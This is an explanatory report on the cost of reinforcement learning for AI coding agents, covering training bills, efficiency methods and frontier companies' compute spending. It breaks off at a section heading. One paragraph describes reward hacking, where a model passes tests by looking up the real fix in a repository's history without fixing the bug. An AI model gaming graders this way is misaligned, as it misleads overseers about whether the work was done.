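# Will capable AI agents keep getting cheaper to train, and has industry settled on a standard reinforcement learning recipe?

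## What does training an agent involve, and which costs are in question?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a code editor or a web browser. To fix a bug, for example, it reads files, runs commands, edits code, runs the tests and submits the result. Companies build agents in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, including a lot of code. All later training is called post-training. In part of it, the model learns to imitate good examples. In another part, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

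People disagree sharply about the future cost of training agents. Some practitioners expect it to become cheap and routine, something an ordinary software company does much as it now runs a database. Others expect the cost to grow for as long as companies want better agents. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people mean different things by "cost", so this section starts with what the money is spent on.

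### How a model learns to fix bugs

Composer 2 is a coding agent from the software company Cursor. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes most of its training. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) with about a trillion parameters, and continued its pretraining on data that was mostly code. The model then went through a short round of imitation on chosen coding tasks, followed by a large RL run inside a close copy of Cursor's own product. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast transcript, Federico Cassano, who led the research, explained that the extra pretraining teaches the model about code libraries and common patterns, while RL teaches it to call tools properly, navigate its environment, and write code that is correct and not just typical.

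Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build training tasks, describe the usual set-up for training an agent to fix a bug. It uses a git repository, which holds a project's code and the history of its changes, set to a point in that history where some of the project's tests fail. The environment is the software in which the agent acts, including an operating system, the files and the tools. The task consists of an instruction to fix the bug and a grader that runs the tests.

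Scoring is often all-or-nothing. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a method for training coding agents, a repair earns 1 if it passes every required test and 0 otherwise. The required tests include those the bug had broken and others that already passed, so a repair earns nothing if it fixes only part of the bug or breaks something else.

The model then attempts the same bug many times over. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and one rollout may take 50 turns of reading, editing and running code. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran the model during Cursor's rollouts, speaks in the same transcript of 16 or 128 attempts at a task. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly by chance. Suppose that 4 out of 16 pass. The average score is then 0.25, the four passing attempts lie above it and the twelve failures below. The training software adjusts the model's parameters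 so that the choices in the four become a little more probable and the choices in the twelve a little less. Then it moves on to other tasks and repeats the process. (The exact formulas vary between companies.)

A single score for the whole attempt gives the model little information, because it doesn't show which of the 50 turns found the bug and which wasted time. If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns almost nothing from the computing that produced them. Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one source suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent. A model therefore needs harder tasks as it improves. Cursor also never trained on the same task twice, so a long run uses up a large supply of them.

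Training also takes many attempts. One stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 128 code-repair tasks with 16 attempts each, or 2,048 attempts for every update of the model. Training levelled off after 40 to 50 updates, or roughly 80,000 to 100,000 attempts. The task was simplified: the model wrote repairs without working inside the repository, and a second language model scored them. This stage raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs, by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used the full loop, with a terminal and real tests, and reported a much larger gain for a small model. Using only pass-or-fail scores, training raised its success rate from 31.3 to 47.9 per cent. The two models and methods differ too much for a fair comparison, but it would be a mistake to assume that a given amount of RL produces a given gain in ability.

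A grader can also reward the wrong thing. A repository's history may contain the real fix, which a human programmer wrote after the point where the task begins, and a model that looks it up will pass every test without fixing anything. This is reward hacking, getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Barber and Denain's sources said resistance to it was the most important quality of a good task. Milder versions also occur. During Composer 2's training, the model began to leave long trains of thought in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them. It already had rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for needless length.

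After this training, Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models of the time. Cursor drew that benchmark from its own engineers' sessions and designed the training to match such work, so the gain is probably close to the largest one should expect. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 had scored 65.1 in Cursor's set-up and 73.0 in its own developer's set-up.

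### What goes on the bill

Will Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, a company that rents out chips and sells hosted training. In a conference workshop, *Modern Post-Training*, Brown (2026) put the chip rental for a large RL run at about $50,000. The run would take about three days and make a thousand updates to GLM-5, an open-weight model of roughly frontier size, on long coding tasks. This low price covers only the chips for the final RL run. It excludes the cost of pretraining GLM-5, the tasks, salaries, and all earlier trial runs.

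The largest omission is the trial runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' spending on research compute, meaning all the computing used to develop models rather than serve customers, went to the runs that produced released models. The share was about 10 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, or some $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 23 per cent for MiniMax and 12 per cent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that were never released. The estimates have wide margins and cover all model development, not just RL, but even if the shares were doubled, final runs would still account for less than half of the spending at all three companies.

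Tasks and environments are the next cost. Outside suppliers mostly charge $200 to $2,000 per task, according to Barber and Denain. Environments also need their own computers, because every attempt at a bug requires a fresh copy of the repository and its tools. Cursor ran each environment in a separate virtual machine, and its system could manage hundreds of thousands of these in a single cluster.

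The last part is staff and software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, broke down the expenses of MiniMax for the first nine months of 2025 and of Z.ai for the first six. Staff accounted for 15 per cent of expenses at MiniMax and 23 per cent at Z.ai, while research compute accounted for 45 and 59 per cent. For Anthropic, the maker of Claude, press reports imply that research compute made up about 42 per cent of spending in 2025, and that staff and all other costs except serving customers made up 30 per cent. Staff write some of the software that a newcomer would have to write, buy or borrow. Cursor's engineers wrote their own low-level chip code and a scheduling system for rollouts, but they still hired Fireworks to run the model during training because, as Cassano put it, they "have finite engineers like everybody else".

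Two people can truthfully give the cost of training a strong coding agent as $50,000 and as hundreds of millions of dollars if they count different expenses. Comparing their figures requires knowing which expenses each includes.

### Three meanings of cost

Even when it covers the same expenses, "the cost of training an agent" can mean three things. The fixed-ability cost is the cost, at a given date, of training a model to a stated level of performance. The frontier cost is the cost of training the most capable model of that date. The follower cost is what a company pays to match an ability that another company has already shown.

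These costs can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in year one the best coding agent fixes 50 of the 100 bugs in a test set and costs $10 million to train. A year later, better methods and cheaper chips let any competent developer train a 50-bug agent for $3 million. The best agent now fixes 80 bugs, but its developer spent $40 million training it. A rival that studies the leader's publications and trains on its agent's outputs reaches 80 bugs for $12 million. The fixed-ability cost has fallen by 70 per cent, while the frontier cost has quadrupled. The rival pays less than a third of what the leader paid, but still more than the best agent cost the year before. In this example, it is true both that agents are getting cheaper to train and that they are getting more expensive to train, though the increase matters more to a firm that wants to keep up.

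In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent for about $2,000, including the cost of generating its data. Instead of using RL, they had a smaller model imitate the recorded attempts of a stronger one. They put the cost at one twenty-sixth of what SkyRL, an earlier agent, had needed to reach the same performance with RL. But the saving depends on having a stronger model to imitate. Shen and colleagues point out that a model trained this way seldom gets far past the one it imitates, and the best model in the world has no stronger model to learn from, so improving it further may require RL. The $2,000 figure is therefore good evidence of what it costs to catch up with a stronger model, but very little evidence of what it costs to improve on the best one.

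### The forecast and its rival

The forecast that agent training will become cheap and routine has no single author. It combines four claims, and the people who hold one of them sometimes doubt another:

1. The fixed-ability cost of agents keeps falling.
2. Recipes converge, a recipe being the full set of choices in an RL run, from the training objective and the selection of tasks to the rule for when to stop.
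3. Know-how spreads quickly from the companies that discover it to the rest.
4. As a result, agent training becomes routine for ordinary firms.

Brown (2025), in *RL Environments at Scale*, comes closest to claiming in general terms that costs are falling. Brown compares AI research to open-source software, where shared tools and good practices build on one another and make it easier for newcomers to start. Shen and colleagues give an example of falling costs but do not predict how long the decline will continue.

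Gradient Flow's *What Startups Taught Me About the Next Layer of AI Infrastructure* states the case for convergence most plainly: across coding, finance, logistics and robotics, "the recipe is surprisingly consistent". That consistency covers only the outline of the loop, in which the model tries a task in some environment and software records and scores the attempt. Two companies can share that outline and still disagree about every setting inside it. In the 2026 workshop, Brown named imitation followed by RL as the main recipe for frontier models, but also mentioned a newer method, now used at many companies, in which a model learns from a teacher's judgement of the model's own attempts.

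Denain and Wu reason that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from publications, rumours or the leader's own model can skip much of the search, so advances can spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) accepts that this happens, but estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs narrows a tenfold gap in computing power several times over and probably does not close it.

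The claim about ordinary firms has the most enthusiastic advocates. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Brown said that most AI companies will want their own research lab, and that post-training is becoming practical and cost-effective for the right sort of problem. Dzhulgakov answered "absolutely" when his interviewer asked whether every application company should look to Cursor as a sign of what is coming. Both men see more customers' training runs than most people do, so their testimony is useful, but they work for companies that sell training services to these firms, and their forecasts of demand need support from outside figures.

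None of the first three claims guarantees the fourth. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability could fall just because chips improve, even if every company keeps its methods secret. Recipes could converge on one that only rich companies can afford. An ordinary firm might be able to train its own agent but see no point if next year's general-purpose model will do the job better. Brown replies to this last worry that the firm's model should keep improving too, through repeated rounds of training that cost little compared with what the firm already spends on running it.

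The rival forecast is that harder tasks and longer rollouts will raise costs faster than better methods lower them. Nathan Lambert argued for much of this in 2025, in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*. RL at that time generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, and the problems people hoped to tackle next would need 1 million to 100 million. To keep the price of one attempt steady, the cost per token would have to fall by a factor of at least ten and perhaps several thousand. Lambert also expected learning to get harder, since a single score at the end would have to cover far more steps, and thought that major discoveries and better infrastructure would have to come first. His forecast has proved partly right. By 2026 Cursor was training on rollouts of millions of tokens. The model learned to summarise its own work whenever it ran out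 of room, a fairly simple remedy for one of the obstacles. Cassano still lists the difficulty of tracing a final score back to individual steps among the problems that grow with length.

A second argument for rising costs does not depend on the length of rollouts. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as observing that RL performance climbs with the logarithm of training time. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes a multiple of the training that the previous one took, and SemiAnalysis calls this scaling "enormously expensive". Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm, argue that the major gains in ability have come from spending more compute on RL. If both points are right, a company that wants to lead has to keep spending. OpenAI's budget is consistent with this. Epoch AI reports that the company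 committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times the figure for 2025. But that sum includes the cost of serving customers, so it does not by itself show that training has become more expensive.

The two forecasts contradict each other less than they seem to, because the optimists mostly have fixed-ability and follower cost in mind, while Lambert and SemiAnalysis are writing about the frontier. They do conflict over the ordinary firm, because how routine its training can be depends on how good its agent has to be. A company that needs an agent to process its own invoices can wait for the price of that ability to fall, but one that sells a coding agent in competition with OpenAI has to keep up with a level of ability that rises every few months.

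If capable agents keep getting cheaper to train, thousands of firms will be able to build them, and so will people no regulator has heard of. If not, that ability will stay with a handful of companies and whoever they choose to supply. The answer also affects laws that single out AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. These laws use computing as a proxy for ability, which works only while dangerous abilities remain expensive. Epoch AI expects anything the best models can do to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, which would put abilities that once needed a very large training run within reach of developers well below the legal threshold. Denain and Wu observe that discussions of compute thresholds often count only the final training run, leaving out the experiments that use most of the computing. A firm that adds a few days of RL to somebody else's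 open-weight model may also do only a small part of the total training itself, so a rule that counted only the firm's own share could miss it. If the most capable agents of the day remain expensive to train, a threshold would still cover them, but it would be no better at covering smaller models with last year's abilities.

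## Is a given level of ability becoming cheaper to train?

A given level of ability is probably becoming cheaper to train, and quickly, though nobody has measured how quickly for agents. The evidence is a few disclosed training bills, some experiments that reach a known score from the same starting model for less money, and longer records from other kinds of AI. Nearly all of it suggests that costs are falling. But the largest savings come from models that answer maths questions in one go, and an agent's rollout can easily cost a hundred times as much as a maths answer.

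### Turning arithmetic into dollars

Researchers count training compute in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer), while chip owners charge by the GPU-hour, the use of one AI chip for one hour. To get from one to the other:

dollars = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the term in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour.

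DeepSeek-R1 is a good worked example because outsiders estimated its cost before its developer disclosed it. R1 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and trained with RL to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated that the RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, or about 20 per cent of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek used NVIDIA's H800 chips, which peak at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30 per cent utilisation, which Epoch AI assumes for a similar run, one chip does about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The RL would then take about 556,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.1 million at $2 an hour.

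DeepSeek first disclosed R1's training cost in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, an initial version trained by RL alone, used 512 chips for about 198 hours. That is 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Training R1 itself took another 41,000 GPU-hours and creating the examples for its imitation stage took 5,000, bringing the total to $294,000. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.788 million GPU-hours and cost about $5.6 million, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *deepseek v3*. R1-Zero's RL therefore cost about 3.6 per cent as much as the base model.

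The outside estimate was four to five times too high. The count of operations must have been too large, because a wrong guess about utilisation can't explain an error of that size. To fit 6 × 10²³ FLOP into 101,000 hours, the chips would have had to run at 165 per cent of their 16-bit peak, or at an implausible 83 per cent of their faster 8-bit peak. That count accompanied an estimate that the model had generated about 2 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI warned of many uncertainties.

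An estimate of this quality was accurate enough to show that RL cost little compared with pretraining in early 2025, but not to track a trend. Comparing an estimate of $1 million for R1 with $300,000 for a similar run a year later would suggest a threefold fall in price that never happened. Even the disclosed cost excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

### What developers have disclosed

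The largest disclosed RL cost is from another Chinese developer, MiniMax. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes three weeks of RL on 512 H800s, about 258,000 GPU-hours, at a rental cost of $534,700. The newer reports mostly concern small models. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches for documents and writes research reports. In *PocketRL*, Chung and Du (2026) trained maths models on consumer graphics cards.

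The closest thing to a 2026 cost figure for a large agent model is an estimate by NVIDIA, which sells the chips, for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters. *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* (Burke, 2026) reports that a run with 20 billion tokens of rollouts would cost about $84,000 on the older Hopper chips, at $4.20 per million tokens, and $2,400 on the newer GB300, at $0.12. Burke warns that these are the vendor's numbers and rest on illustrative assumptions.

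The assumed run also seems to leave out much of what made the model good. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes more than ten separately trained specialist teacher models, and two rounds in which the main model learned from the teachers' scoring of its attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 63.5 after imitation, 65.8 after the general RL stage, and 71.7 only after both rounds with the teachers. NVIDIA still credits the $84,000 run with 0.85 units of "intelligence" per $1,000, which equals the full 71.7 divided by 84.

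| Date | Model and parameters | GPU-hours | Dollars | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 147,000 (H800) | $294,000 | 49.2 on SWE-bench Verified, 97.3 on the maths test MATH-500 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 253 billion | 140,000 (H100) | about $280,000 at $2 an hour | Comparable to DeepSeek-R1 | Epoch AI |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1, 456 billion | about 258,000 (H800) | $534,700 | Comparable to the original DeepSeek-R1 or better | *MiniMax-M1* |
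| June 2026 | DeepRubric-8B, 8 billion | 750 (A100) | – | Matches or beats DR Tulu-8B, an earlier research agent | Zhu and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | – | $2,400 to $84,000, illustrative | 71.7 on SWE-bench Verified | Burke |
| November 2026 | PocketRL-7B, 7 billion | 7.3 (RTX 5090) | $4.71 | 79.9 on MATH-500 | Chung and Du |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B after RL, 27 billion | 36 (RTX 5090) | $23.53 | 94.3 on MATH-500 | Chung and Du |

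The steep drop in the dollar column is very weak evidence that a given level of ability is becoming cheaper to train. In the last row, for example, Chung and Du spent $23.53 to bring a model to 94.3 on MATH-500, within a few points of what DeepSeek reached for $294,000. But their starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, already scored 80.8, and the $23.53 leaves out what its developer spent on the earlier training that produced most of the final model's ability.

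RL's share of total training compute also varies widely. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the released RL run, or 1.4 per cent of the roughly 53,000 for all the stages it counts. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the main RL stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for continued pretraining, imitation and preference training combined. The papers also differ in what they count as part of a run. The Indic figures exclude tests, retries and discarded runs, while the Cantonese paper gives a second total, 46 per cent higher, that includes failed attempts.

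GPU-hours also vary in price and computing power. Training the maths model DeepScaleR took 3,800 hours on A100s, an older chip, and cost about $4,500, or $1.18 an hour. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses an April 2026 price of $2.49 an hour for an H100, and Chung and Du's figures from November imply about $2.80. *Athanor* (2026), a study in which AI agents ran a post-training project over four days, used $3.49 in October. Going by these prices, the rent for a given chip has not fallen this year, so any saving has to come from using fewer hours or a chip that does more for the money.

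### Chips, algorithms, data and base models

Longer cost records exist for other kinds of AI. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 to train GPT-2, an early language model. His llm.c software reproduced it for $672 in July 2024, and nanochat, a later project, reached a comparable score for about $73 in January 2026. The cost, which covers only pretraining, fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Better chips, training text and algorithms all contributed.

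For RL, the best precedent is KataGo (2019), David Wu's program for the board game Go. It overtook Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, whereas ELF had needed thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Wu estimated that this was a 50-fold reduction in computation. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules give every game a correct score at no cost and the program generates its own training data by playing against itself.

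For language models, Chung and Du's experiments roughly separate the savings due to chips from those due to software. They timed 100 updates of a 7-billion-parameter model in several publicly available training programs. On H100s, PocketRL cost $4.99 and the cheapest alternative cost $12.94, so better software cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. Moving PocketRL to a consumer RTX 5090 cut the cost by a further factor of 3.6, to $1.40. The chip reduced the cost by a larger factor than the software here, but the two are linked, because only PocketRL could fit the job on a single consumer card without moving part of it into the computer's ordinary memory.

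It fits because the method stores much less. Standard training keeps a high-precision copy of every weight (the numbers that make up the model) and running averages of past adjustments to it, which takes about 113 gigabytes for this model. PocketRL records the adjustments only along the few directions in which each layer's inputs vary most. In tests on a smaller model, these directions kept about 45 per cent of the adjustment signal, compared with 7 per cent for random directions. PocketRL also stores the weights in a shorter format, adding half a byte per weight to carry the rounding error forward so that small changes aren't lost. Memory use falls to 18 gigabytes. An AI agent found the main methods after Chung and Du gave it the goal of training a competitive model on one such card.

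The finished PocketRL-7B model cost $4.71, against estimates of $54 to $1,077 for six earlier models. All seven started from the same base model, so a better base cannot explain the saving. PocketRL-7B averaged 43.0 per cent over six maths tests, slightly below two of the earlier models, the cheaper of which scored 45.0 per cent for an estimated $112. This suggests that the price of roughly this score fell more than tenfold, and perhaps twentyfold, between models from 2025 and November 2026.

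Changing the training objective can also reduce the training needed to reach a given level of ability. MiniMax's objective, CISPO, matched an earlier objective on a maths competition with half as many updates, using the same 32-billion-parameter starting model and the same questions. The usual objectives limit how far one update can change the probability of any word, and this limit discarded rare words such as "wait" and "however", where the model reconsiders its reasoning. CISPO caps the weight of these words instead, so the model still learns from them.

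Better data can save at least as much. Zhu and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as DR Tulu, the earlier research agent, and used a similar RL method, but matched DR Tulu's performance with about one thirteenth of the RL GPU-hours. They changed how the tasks were made. They first gathered documents into a tree of narrower and narrower sub-questions, then derived both the research question and the marking criteria from it, so that the grader rewarded what the question asked for. The usual approach is to write a question and then ask a language model what a good answer should contain, which tends to produce incomplete or poorly supported criteria. However, the factor of 13 counts only RL computing. Zhu and colleagues also used other companies' models to build and check some 9,000 tasks, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write the demonstrations for a short imitation stage.

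Some researchers suspect that most of what is called algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Epoch AI leans towards this view for RL, attributing much of the likely gain since OpenAI's first reasoning models to better and more varied tasks and environments. The source of the savings matters for forecasting costs, though others who accept the point about data argue that savings count whatever their source. Anyone can copy a better objective once it is published, and it may work in every field, whereas better tasks for writing research reports do little for an agent that has to process invoices. If data accounts for most of the decline, each new ability will be expensive to train at first. PocketRL and CISPO show that better methods alone can save a lot on the same data, but both results are from maths, where good questions and answers were already plentiful.

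Stronger base models probably explain much of the fall in cost that newcomers see. A firm that downloads this year's open-weight model starts closer to its target and needs less RL to get there, so it spends less even if RL itself hasn't improved. Whether the full cost of reaching a given level of ability has also fallen depends on what the base model cost to train and how many users share that cost.

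### How much of this carries over to agents

*Glasseek* (2026) trained a search agent with 9 billion parameters for 100 updates, each with 16 tasks and eight attempts per task. Those 12,800 attempts took 1,536 GPU-hours. Chung and Du's timing test used the same number of attempts, but at maths questions and with a model of 7 billion parameters. It took 1.8 GPU-hours with PocketRL on one H100, and 18.6 GPU-hours with the slowest H100 set-up they tried. Each attempt by the search agent therefore took about 80 to 850 times as many GPU-hours as a maths attempt, though differences in chips and software may explain part of the gap.

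Small agents are still cheap to train in absolute terms. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports about 288 GPU-hours for each RL run on an agent with 8 billion parameters. The 132 runs in *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) averaged 92 GPU-hours each. At $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, runs ranging from that average to Glasseek's 1,536 GPU-hours cost roughly $230 to $4,600 each, excluding tasks, staff and failed attempts.

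Several experiments from 2026 try to bring this down by cutting the parts of a rollout from which the model learns nothing. *PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA and Berkeley, splits recordings of an expert's successful attempts into single turns. The model tries several possible next actions at each turn, and the method keeps only the turns where some actions work and others fail. The model then trains on short attempts from these points instead of playing out the whole task. A checker accepts any action that would do the job, since a good command often differs from the one in the recording. The filter matters a great deal because 71 per cent of randomly chosen turns gave no learning signal.

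On SWE-bench, PivotRL came close to the accuracy of full RL with a quarter as many turns of rollout. But in the same paper, plain imitation of the same recordings, which needs no rollouts, did better on SWE-bench Verified. The starting model solved 19.1 per cent of the tasks, PivotRL raised this to 32.7, and imitation raised it to 37.4, so imitation may still be the better choice for a firm that wants only a coding agent. PivotRL scored 5 to 10 points higher than imitation on the other three agent benchmarks. It also preserved the model's abilities in unrelated fields such as maths and science, where imitation lowered scores by an average of 9.5 points.

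*Where to Start, How to Move* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that replays the opening of a successful attempt and lets the model take over near the end. As the model improves, it takes over earlier. Early in training, this head start cut the share of task groups in which every attempt failed from 43 to 26 per cent. On one benchmark, GPU time fell by about 8 per cent and scores rose by 7 points; on another, GPU time fell by about 21 per cent and scores rose by 4 points. These savings are modest compared with PivotRL's factor of four, but they are measured in GPU time, which is closer to what a company pays for.

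A method can need fewer updates or shorter rollouts and still cost more if it adds work elsewhere. *More Methods, Better Agents?* therefore recommends judging efficiency by end-to-end training time. CISPO halved the number of updates and PivotRL used a quarter of the turns, but neither figure measures end-to-end time. PivotRL and the head start also require successful attempts to start from, usually from a stronger model, so they mainly help a company catch up.

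### The cost of use is a different quantity

The best-known estimate of falling costs is for running models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. An OpenAI model from April 2025 used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, while one from that December used about 5 million. Because the newer model has a higher price per token, the cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

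That is the price a user pays per job after someone else has trained the model, and it can fall because training spending has risen. Developers make models cheaper to run by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation, and by training models to reason more briefly. Both require spending up front. Epoch AI adds that distilled models tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so the estimate may overstate the trend.

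The costs of training and running a model overlap, since a model in RL spends much of its time generating text, just as it does for customers. In the main RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 81 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 87 per cent for the larger. Faster chips and better software for running models therefore cut the cost of training too. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims up to 35 times lower cost per token for its Vera Rubin chips than for the GB300, though these are early results from the vendor. If even a fifth of that gain reaches ordinary RL runs, chips will cut training costs more over the next year or two than any of the agent methods above.

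### The series nobody has

Theory gives good reason to expect the decline to continue. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models a developer with a fixed budget. Suppose each year chips do *h* times as much arithmetic per dollar, and better algorithms and data make each operation *a* times as effective. After *t* years the same budget buys (*h* × *a*)ᵗ times as much effective compute, so the cost of a fixed score should fall by that factor. With made-up values of 1.4 for *h* and 3 for *a*, it would fall about 300-fold in four years. On any benchmark with a maximum score, cheap models eventually score close to expensive ones.

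A given level of ability needs to be defined precisely, however. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. An agent that fixes a bug 95 times out of 100 may look similar in a table to one that fixes it 90 times, but it could take about 90 times as much compute to train.

A reasonable guess is that the cost of RL for agents falls several-fold each year. The guess rests on one good comparison between agents, Zhu and colleagues' factor of 13, and on maths results that may not carry over to agents. Measuring the fall would require choosing an agent benchmark and a score, then recording each year the lowest training cost at which anyone reached that score, using the same software for every test. DeepSeek-R1's 49.2 on SWE-bench Verified would be a natural starting point because DeepSeek has disclosed the cost of both the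 RL and the base model.

Each entry would need two totals. The first would cover what a newcomer pays when it starts from a free open-weight model, including tasks and failed runs. The second would add the cost of pretraining that model and any teacher whose outputs went into it. Keeping some of the test tasks secret would also help. Developers train on data that resembles the public benchmarks, so the cost of reaching a given score can fall a long way without the underlying ability getting cheaper.

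## Why do the leading companies keep spending more?

The leading companies keep spending more because they use efficiency gains to build better models rather than to cut their spending. Customers move to the newest models within months, so a company that held its budget flat would probably lose them, even as it became cheaper to reach a given level of ability. Anthropic's recent accounts show how large the spending has become. Outsiders can estimate how much of it goes to research, but can only guess how much goes to RL.

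### Cheaper training and larger budgets

Both trends fit into one equation:

growth in spending = growth in effective compute used / growth in efficiency

Effective compute is computing measured by what it achieves. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many operations, each operation counts double. Efficiency means effective compute per dollar, so cheaper chips, better algorithms and better data all raise it. Effective compute therefore equals spending times efficiency. This equation is true by definition, so it can't explain why companies spend more, but it shows that budgets can rise while the cost of a given result falls.

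To take made-up numbers, suppose a company uses 12 times as much effective compute as last year and gets 4 times as much from each dollar. Its spending triples, say from $100 million to $300 million, even though repeating last year's training would cost only $25 million.

The company could have trained the same model again and kept the other $75 million, but it has a strong reason to spend the money, because ability rises slowly with compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If efficiency rises fourfold a year and the budget stays flat, halving the error rate takes about 3.2 years. If the budget also triples every year, it takes 1.8 years, which is 17 months sooner, and the annual budget grows about sevenfold in that time.

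Sales figures suggest that a lead of that size is worth a lot. *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, the journalist 许's Chinese-language summary of a SemiAnalysis discussion, reports that Anthropic earned about 80 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from models released since April. Prices for existing abilities also fall. Anthropic estimated that price reductions cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second quarter and the third, according to Sacra's investor-research profile, *Anthropic*. The best model available in spring earns much less by autumn, even if it is still useful.

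Anthropic has a further reason to keep spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of its business plan as using AI to build better AI faster, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that believes this will treat a cut in research spending as a threat to its survival. The belief is enough to explain the budget even if it is wrong, though a prospectus is partly a sales document.

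Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern across the wider industry and calls it a Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. As computing gets cheaper, its use grows faster than its price falls, so total spending rises.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

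The Anthropic figures are unusually good because the company had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. According to Sacra, these accounts show that compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. This 4.3-fold increase agrees well with the longer trend. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts personnel costs at $1.7 billion in the third quarter, about a sixth of the computing bill, and most of it was stock-based pay.

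Outsiders know about OpenAI's spending mainly from press reports and the company's own statements. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion, around three times the 2024 figure. The $50 billion commitment for 2026 would be another tripling.

Some of the growth in spending comes from higher prices. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under contracts of several years. It doesn't disclose the premium, but if it were 50 per cent, about a sixth of the quarter's bill would have gone on the premium alone. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company also doesn't disclose what it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its main cloud partners. Without those figures,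 outsiders can't calculate exactly how much more computing the extra money bought.

Anthropic expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, which would raise its efficiency as defined by the equation above. Its total bill will very probably keep rising anyway. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of its purchase commitments and leases fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, well above its current annual rate of spending on computing.

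### How much of the bill is research?

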